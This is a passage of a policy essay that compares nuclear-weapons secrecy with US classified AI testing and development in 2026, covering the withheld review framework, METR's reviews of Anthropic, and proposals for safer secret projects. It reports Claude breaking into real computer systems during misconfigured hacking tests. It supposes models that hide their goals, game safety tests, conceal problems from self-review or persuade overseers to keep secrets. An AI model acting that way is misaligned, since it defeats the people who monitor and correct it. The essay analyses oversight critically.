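The American asbestos industry hid a hazard for even longer without government secrecy. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of one manufacturer, wrote to a lawyer at another, Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Companies paid for research on condition that they controlled what the scientists published. In 1949 a Johns-Manville doctor advised against telling workers that their X-rays showed early lung damage if they could still work. Lawyers for injured workers obtained Simpson's letters in 1977, 42 years after he wrote the first. By then asbestos had killed thousands of Americans,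 and it has since killed tens of thousands more. Unlike weapons contractors, asbestos companies had no government indemnity. Once their papers came out, lawsuits drove Johns-Manville into bankruptcy in 1982, and no weapons contractor suffered anything comparable.

The US Navy's reactor programme was also secret and had little outside oversight for most of its history, yet GAO (1991) judged its safety measures adequate. In more than 1,700 incident reports, GAO found no accident that had damaged reactor fuel. It also saw no pattern of classifying documents to hide problems. The programme's field offices carried out 919 audits in three years.

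### The case for secrecy and its limits

In 1957 the AEC commissioner Willard Libby made a serious argument for nuclear testing, in reply to a public appeal against it by the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer. Libby argued that the risk from fallout was very small compared with the risk of falling behind the Soviet Union. If the tests helped to prevent a nuclear war, they might have been worth several thousand deaths. But the public needed roughly correct figures to judge that trade-off, and the thyroid dose estimates that witnesses gave Congress in 1959 were only a tenth to a fifth of the average that the National Cancer Institute later calculated. Libby's argument supports testing, and perhaps secrecy about bomb designs, but it doesn't justify withholding information about fallout in milk.

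The Soviet threat was real too. In the 1940s, American codebreakers on a project called VENONA found evidence that Soviet spies had reached Los Alamos. The Moynihan Commission accepted that governments need secrets of this kind, citing wartime codebreaking and military surprise. Yet its chairman thought VENONA also showed how secrecy can mislead a government. A Soviet agent had told Moscow about the project by 1948, but American officials kept it from the CIA until 1952, and President Truman may never have known about it. News of Savannah River's accidents similarly failed to reach headquarters.

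The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that American nuclear secrecy was never a single settled system and that insiders fought over it from the beginning. The record of the weapons complex supports this. Even the Army's Chemical Corps wanted to announce its radiological tests in Utah, but it lost the argument. Such disputes make it harder to excuse the outcome as an inevitable result of the Cold War.

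Quist, who worked within the classification system, accepts that a government must keep some secrets, but he thinks unnecessary secrecy about fallout probably contributed significantly to the AEC's loss of public trust. That loss also harmed the programme, since people who distrusted the agency would not believe it even when it was right.

The Moynihan Commission proposed a law requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of releasing information before they classified it, and to leave it unclassified if they had significant doubt. Classification would expire after ten years unless an agency recertified it. After 30 years, the government would have to release the information unless it could show that doing so would cause harm. Congress never passed the law.

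If the law had been in force from 1945 and had covered Restricted Data, its 30-year limit would have let Hanford's neighbours read the 1945 release records in 1975 instead of 1986. But a child exposed at birth would already have been 30, so the law's earlier stages would have mattered more. At the ten-year review in 1955, the AEC would have had to justify keeping the iodine figures secret. It might well have succeeded, because the figures revealed information about plutonium output. The law would have made no difference to the uranium miners, because the government had not classified the danger they faced.

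## How much US frontier AI work is already secret

The Atomic Energy Act makes data on nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, but no American law does the same for AI research. Private companies train the country's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and keep many of their methods as trade secrets. A company may publish its trade secrets whenever it likes, but not information the government has classified.

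Classified AI development means training, testing or improving a model when the work, or the evidence about the model's safety, is classified. An agency running a finished model on a secret network is classified use. As of December 2026, American agencies use frontier models on classified networks, and the government has ordered classified testing of new ones. It has not announced a secret project to train its own frontier model, though one could exist.

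### Models on classified networks

In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network with no connection to the internet. The model could read secret files but did not learn from them. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of Claude models adapted for agencies that handle classified material. These models refuse to work with such material less often than the public versions do.

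Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed over the terms of a contract for classified systems, and the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI signed its own contract for such systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, as the Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 28 August a federal judge ruled the government's actions against Anthropic unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

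The weapons laboratories also have a frontier model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply one of its reasoning models to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's servers, so OpenAI guards the weights of its best models. Later that year it had this model's weights carried into Los Alamos, where staff installed them on a supercomputer called Venado for work on a classified network. OpenAI said the work would include nuclear security, and that its own researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. OpenAI had already trained the model, so this is classified use rather than classified development.

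DOE is both a weapons agency and a host for frontier AI. In July 2025 it chose four of its sites for private AI data centres: Oak Ridge, Savannah River, Paducah and the Idaho National Laboratory. The first three had made material for bombs. Work in a data centre is not automatically classified because the building is on DOE land.

The department's security role is also growing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for national security. He told agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He also told the Energy Secretary, the Defense Secretary and the heads of the intelligence agencies to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. The research service thought this could include joint testing,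 research and development.

### Testing before June 2026

DOE was testing models for nuclear risks before the White House had a general policy on classified tests. In 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons complex, began checking whether Claude would reveal information useful to a bomb-maker. Anthropic could not easily have done this alone, because some of the correct answers are Restricted Data. The two organisations then built a filter that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic announced in 2025 that the filter was 96 per cent accurate in early tests.

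Under agreements with the Commerce Department, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the department's standards institute access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover every frontier company. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the department signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in May 2026.

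The department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had been publishing reports on the models it reviewed. In June, officials told it to pause publication while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources.

### Executive Order 14409

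Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

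Their first task was to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA's director, the White House's cyber and science advisers, and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not mention dangers beyond hacking and related skills, such as help with making biological weapons.

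The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the companies. A developer could use it to find out whether a model was covered, then give the government access under rules on confidentiality and security. The two sides would also choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. Under the order, government access can last up to 30 days before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". That release may come before the public one, although news reports usually describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

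Trump did not require the agencies to publish the benchmarks, the threshold, any test results or the framework. The only documents he told an agency to "release" were directives and guidance on cybersecurity. He gave no reason in the order for classifying the benchmarks. He said that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

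The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary scheme would miss models whose developers declined to take part. The order also provided no new funding. It separately set up a clearinghouse, later named Gold Eagle, where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

### A framework shown to some companies

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give details only to companies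 taking part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended those meetings and spoke anonymously. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

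By then the government had influenced several releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Anthropic worked with officials to strengthen the models' security before making them available again. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. A wider release followed on 9 July, the day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it. Google also gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

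### Reasons and objections

Officials have said little publicly about why they kept the framework private. A White House official told Axios on 3 August that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The next day the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of "specific security concerns" about the technology and said companies were sensitive to them too. In his remarks, reported in CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), he mainly argued against fixed rules. He thought any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours and wanted a flexible structure for sharing information with industry.

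In August, several senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also asked for an unclassified answer about current policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

In September more than two dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, called on the White House to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the groups thought secrecy could favour the biggest companies by leaving open-source developers uninformed. The Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also warned of "a loss of public trust".

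Other critics objected that the scheme was not voluntary. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary preapproval system in practice, citing the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress agreed, though it accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. It argued that, without public rules, a president could favour one political party by secretly giving it early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. The legal website Just Security added that the government could not lawfully require permits without authority from Congress, and that the order cited none.

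A Semafor columnist agreed that secret testing does not inspire confidence, but thought the government had little to hide yet because its methods were so undeveloped.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 1 September it sued four parts of the government to enforce the request (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*).

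Two weeks later the White House science office produced 132 pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. He learned little except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussion.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower search, which included the text of the framework. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list, which the table below summarises. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the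 refusal.

| Withheld records | Dates (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, cited as the record on legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information the government has classified for national security. The office wrote that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", although the White House official quoted in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Exemption 3 applies where another law requires or permits secrecy, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government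 said it had chosen the trusted partners from customer lists companies had submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 covers legal advice and internal deliberations, including the president's.

The earliest message about trusted partners dates from the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, and five weeks before the date on the framework. Protect Democracy had also requested records setting out the terms for companies that join Gold Eagle, but the list contains none.

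The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. When Bot Mutiny reported the refusal on 6 November, it had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### Proposals for a national AI project

The best-known forecast of a secret government project to build AI is *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected the government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood that AI might soon surpass people and decide the balance of military power. The leading companies might keep their names and join more or less voluntarily, much as Boeing works for the Pentagon. But their core researchers, perhaps a few hundred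 people, would move to a secure site, and the government would control the work. At the end of 2026, before the dates he predicted, private companies still train the leading models and sell them to the public.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental tasks. It proposed giving AI and data centre companies long-term government contracts and priority in obtaining supplies. It did not say the programme should be secret.

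Congress has not created such a programme. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. DOE is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research. The mission is public, and its stated purpose is scientific discovery rather than general intelligence. However, DOE must follow classification rules for any secret data it uses.

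*America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, examined what a government-backed superintelligence project would need to be secure. They found that existing data centres were vulnerable to sabotage and spying, and relied on parts made in China. They also thought the project would need checks to stop a few people from gaining control of a superintelligent system. The government has not announced a project based on their plan, though NSPM-11 directs agencies to work on data centre security, one of the problems they raised.

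Classified AI development may start on a smaller scale than a national project. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Some writers on AI policy have suggested going further and classifying AI research itself to restrain dangerous systems, but no law does so.

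In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the government was unlikely to take over the AI companies outright and would instead gain control more gradually, through regulation, contracts and security requirements. By December 2026 the government had used export controls to take two models off the market, obtained a limited launch of a third, and contracted for AI on classified systems. It had also set up classified testing, in which the companies' participation was still formally voluntary.

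## What the nuclear record predicts for classified AI development

The history of the weapons complex suggests six predictions about classified AI development. The table gives the condition each depends on and what would disprove it. No American agency has announced a classified project to train a frontier model, so the evidence so far comes from classified testing and from what AI companies keep confidential for commercial reasons.

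| Prediction | Condition | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Officials will classify evidence about a model's safety along with evidence about its abilities. | The safety evidence reveals the abilities. | An agency regularly publishes the safety findings of classified tests, including bad ones. |
| Some of the secrecy will protect people from embarrassment and lawsuits. | The people who decide what to withhold would also take the blame. | Inspectors who see everything find a security reason for nearly all of it. |
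| The organisation that wants a model will have the final say on its safety. | No outsider can delay the model. | An outside body delays a model against that organisation's wishes. |
| Staff warnings will stay inside the project. | Staff have no safe, legal way to take a warning outside their chain of command. | Warnings regularly reach Congress or an independent board within weeks, and the staff who gave them keep their jobs. |
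| The public will learn of serious failures late, and through outsiders. | Outsiders cannot observe the failures, and nobody has to report them publicly. | The project itself announces most serious failures within a year. |
| Staff will fix the dangers they can measure and miss others. | Some serious dangers are hard to measure. | Outside reviewers with full access find no serious danger that staff had missed. |

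### Safety evidence that reveals abilities

Hanford's iodine figures were sensitive because they could help someone estimate how much plutonium the plant made. AI tests can have the same problem. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network measures both how dangerous the model is and how useful it would be to an intelligence agency. Executive Order 14409 calls for classified benchmarks of this kind.

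Companies face a similar overlap even without classification. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the dangers of frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models do most of its research might build much more powerful ones before anyone is ready for them. According to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers.

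Such removals don't always matter. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, with a few noted exceptions, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. The overlap is therefore probably strongest for tests of a model's abilities. An agency could publish much of what it knows about how well staff monitor a model without telling a rival how to build one.

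METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report illustrates how withheld evidence can mislead readers. Anthropic had argued that there was little risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody intended, a problem called misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of its safeguards. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

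Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut any part of it. It did neither, so the public learned of the weakness. Reviewers of a classified project would need the government's permission to publish, and could be prosecuted for publishing without it.

### Embarrassment and lawsuits

At AI companies, as at the AEC, the people who would be blamed for a failure usually decide what to withhold. Yet Anthropic has disclosed a good deal of embarrassing information. A cybersecurity writer's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company admitted an eleven-month gap in its automated screening, which changed its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other admissions, including a case in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

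The agency and its contractors did not volunteer the information in any of the nine nuclear cases, so these admissions are evidence against the prediction. The reactor incidents at Savannah River hurt nobody, yet the public did not hear of them for decades, so the fact that the admitted mistakes also hurt nobody doesn't seem enough to explain why they were admitted.

A classified project would have weaker reasons to be candid. It would not need to win ordinary customers' trust, and the government could promise to cover its contractors' losses. A 1958 law already lets agencies indemnify defence contractors against unusually hazardous risks. The weapons plants worked under similar promises, so the AEC's insurance staff had reason to worry about what injured workers might read.

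### Who judges the model

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the threshold for early government testing and decides which models meet it. As an intelligence agency, the NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's errors.

The article proposes bringing in research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and experience of working with these agencies. They do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which wants to use the models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, so the centres would have roughly the same role as the AEC's expert advisory panels, whose advice the agency could ignore.

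Anthropic has tried another arrangement, giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team in October 2026, as Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis, but it can remove confidential details. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replied that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR acknowledges its staff's social ties to AI companies. Gyges is right that the comparison fails, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

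METR has nevertheless caught errors without any formal power. When it reviewed an earlier risk report, METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and judged the report's own evidence inadequate. DOE had no such check in August 1988, when it approved a restart at Savannah River using an analysis that nobody outside Du Pont had reviewed.

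In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) make a broader case for independent oversight now that people view frontier AI as a national asset. The nuclear record supports their case, because officials also regarded plutonium as a national asset and were therefore reluctant to let anyone else slow its production.

### Whistleblowers in classified work

Staff who want to take a warning outside a classified project have only patchy legal protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reviewed the law as of September 2025. Since 2013, employees of government contractors have been protected when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who suspected that a model was hiding its goals might struggle to meet this test, because experts disagree about how likely such dangers are.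 Hastings-Woodhouse suggested protecting anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

The 2013 law also has a large exception for intelligence work. A contractor's employee who tested models for the NSA would have to rely on separate rules, which protect reports to certain officials, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. None of these laws lets anyone give classified information to a reporter.

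People in unclassified work are somewhat better protected. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids frontier AI companies from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities. It also requires companies to tell the state about serious safety incidents. But it lets them cut trade secrets and national security information from the documents they must publish, and a state cannot authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California was still deciding how to implement the law in November 2026.

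The prediction about warnings therefore looks likely to hold for a secret programme, unless Congress changes the law. Even a warning that reached Congress might achieve little, since the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was a weak check on safety despite its access to secrets.

### How failures come out

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' computer systems. All three happened while Claude was taking hacking tests built by an outside firm. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests, so Claude was connected to the real internet.

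To find these cases, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model wrote and did. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in from January. They then searched 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan picked out 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and that Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious. Using Claude to check its own logs is a weak safeguard if the model would conceal problems, though people could not practically have read that many.

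Anthropic itself published the fourth case in September, eight months after it happened, compared with a median delay of 28 years in the nine nuclear cases. This counts against the prediction that disclosure comes late and from outsiders, although staff found the case only because they were preparing records for an outsider.

The investigators also had a detailed record to search, whereas nobody had properly measured the iodine in St George's milk. An AI project that keeps its logs can search them years later for a danger nobody had thought of at the time. In a classified project the logs would also be secret, so only people with clearances could search them.

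### Dangers that are hard to measure

Hanford's staff, working in secret, cut daily iodine emissions a thousandfold because they could measure the iodine and knew how to reduce it. AI developers have no comparable way to measure or reduce misalignment. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a behavioural test, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or just better at the test.

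Even reviewers with extensive access may not be able to settle such questions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Krywko (2026) adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods.

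Cotra thinks outside evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. AI companies find it hard to share details with competitors privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from public reports. Publication could also help outside scientists contribute, and they gain less from moving fast than company staff do. It would let people judge the evaluators too, including METR. A classified project would lose most of these benefits. But openness would not guarantee a quick answer, since scientists worked openly for decades on why radon seemed too weak to cause the miners' cancers.

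### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the dangers of secret development in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that companies typically had a new ability for three to nine months before they announced it. He expected the leaders of a project that reached artificial general intelligence to keep it secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition or a shutdown. Meanwhile, they would use the system to build more powerful ones.

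Only a few dozen people would then be working out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Unlike most flaws in a model, the wrong goals might lead it to try to stop its makers from noticing the problem. If the model were capable and trusted enough, one such failure could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a superhuman system that its makers wrongly believed to be safe. If its makers did control it, they could use it to take over the government.

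He proposed keeping a model's weights secret but telling the public what the model could do. Companies would publish a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they used internally, and let employees criticise the safety case in public. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem.

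A simple calculation shows why numbers might matter. If each reviewer independently has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw, the chance that *n* reviewers all miss it is

0.99^*n*,

which is 74 per cent for 30 reviewers and 5 per cent for 300. But real reviewers are not independent, since people who use the same tests tend to miss the same things. And if no existing method can reveal the flaw, each reviewer's chance is zero and adding more does not help. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest for flaws that a fresh pair of eyes could find, such as the weak monitoring that METR noticed.

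Kokotajlo used to think openness would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would learn of a secret project anyway. The Manhattan Project, he pointed out, hid from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. (A few congressional leaders did know from 1944, because the Army needed their help with funding.)

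Readers who discussed *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on the forum LessWrong disputed this. One doubted that American companies could spy on each other as well as the Soviets had spied on Los Alamos, and argued that published results would show competitors which research worked and help them raise money. Another answered that people in the industry mostly knew this already, and that the real question was how a rule for every company would change what they all spent on safety.

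A third reader argued that power would go to whoever chose the system's goals, even if the public was watching. Telling the president might give that power to the president. The uranium mines support this objection. The danger there was public by 1960, but enforcement remained patchy for years because knowing about it gave miners no power over the owners. Another reader strengthened Kokotajlo's case by pointing out that a model with something to hide would benefit from secrecy, and might persuade its few overseers to tell nobody else.

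### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Outsiders could detect radioactive contamination without anyone's permission. Kodak detected fallout with Geiger counters, and two scientists found plutonium near Rocky Flats by testing soil. Outsiders cannot test a model's behaviour inside a closed data centre this way, which makes secrecy more dangerous for AI than it was for radioactive contamination. The exception is a model that acts outside the data centre, such as by breaking into another organisation's computers, because the victim might notice.

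AI developers have more reason to be careful than nuclear weapons makers did, because a model that escaped control would threaten them too, while fallout mostly hurt people outside the weapons programme. But staff at Savannah River broke procedures even though they would have been among the first victims of a reactor explosion. Fear also makes people careful only if they believe they are in danger, and Kokotajlo worries about developers who wrongly believe their system is safe.

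AI companies have many users, strong rivals, and employees who can leave and talk. Government testers abroad also examine their models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has reported an incident from its own testing of one of Anthropic's models. A commercial AI company therefore probably could not hide a serious failure for as long as the nuclear weapons complex did. Classification would remove much of this protection against concealment. Outsiders could still test public models related to a secret one, but the two may differ in ways that matter for safety. Claude Gov, for instance, already differs from the public versions of Claude in what it refuses to do.

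Late disclosure is much less useful if AI causes harm quickly. Hanford's neighbours waited four decades for the truth, and the disclosure still led to health studies and lawsuits. If a model could cause a catastrophe within Kokotajlo's three to nine months, even a disclosure as quick as Anthropic's might come too late. Checks before a project trains or uses a model would then matter far more than lawsuits or news reports afterwards. But such a rapid catastrophe is a forecast, and some AI harms may be slow. A flawed model that gave intelligence analysts bad advice for years would be much more like the nuclear cases.

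### The case for secrecy

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy. Yet in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he wants the government to classify the most dangerous models and the methods for building them, and to vet everyone who works on them. Less dangerous models would face lighter rules, including required disclosure.

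The best argument for this is the risk of theft. A spy who learned how much iodine Hanford released could make only a rough estimate of its plutonium production, while copying a model's weights gives a spy the model itself. Theft could also make AI less safe, because a careful project gains little by slowing down if a reckless rival can copy its work and carry on.

According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), anyone with unrestricted access to an AI model's weights could copy them easily. RAND, a policy research organisation, has described five security levels for AI models. The highest would have to withstand spying operations with more than 1,000 staff, which might take years and combine hacking, recruited insiders and tampered hardware. A company would struggle to stop such operations without the government's help.

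Publishing details of a hazard can also create a new one. A warning about milk would have helped parents in St George without making anyone more dangerous, but a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals. Software companies usually fix a flaw before they describe it. The need to fix a flaw first is a good reason to delay publication, but not to keep the flaw secret for ever.

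People with clearances can still inspect a secret project and report publicly on its safety, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has done at the weapons plants. The Navy's reactor programme was also secret, and the GAO judged its safety measures adequate.

These arguments justify hiding a model's weights and some details of the tests, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding whether the model passed. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. Arnold's proposal goes much further. If the methods for building a model are state secrets, many methods for making it safe will probably be secret too, and other companies could not learn from them.

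Vetting would also keep some of the best people off a project. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the top AI researchers originally come from China, and many of them might not get clearances. Inspectors protect the public only if the government appoints them, and the Safety Board was down to one member after October 2025.

### Designing a safer secret project

Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the government should bring AI development into a single project. She proposed seven safety features for such a project, several of which address failures in the nuclear record.

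Technical staff would have to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time they increased a model's effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability on a set list. In an emergency, they could use a channel modelled on CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

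Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker can stop a Toyota production line, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Staff could also take a disagreement to a panel outside their chain of command, through a representative who would keep their names secret. At Savannah River in 1988, the operators knew that their prediction for the reactor was badly wrong, told their supervisor, and carried on with the restart. A rule requiring them to stop under set conditions might have helped them more than the right to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes such rules: risk thresholds that automatically require a pause.

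Her most ambitious idea is a board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project. Staff would have to present a safety case and win a supermajority of the board's votes before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it wider access. She thought there might be no way to make a convincing safety case for very advanced models in time, so the project would probably have to pause.

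A single national project could pause without falling behind another American company, but its leaders would still worry about China. The board would therefore face the most pressure when its judgment mattered most. Its power would also have to come from Congress. Congress gave the nuclear Safety Board no authority to close a plant, partly because some senators feared the effect on weapons production, and it would probably hesitate to grant similar authority over AI if it feared losing a race.
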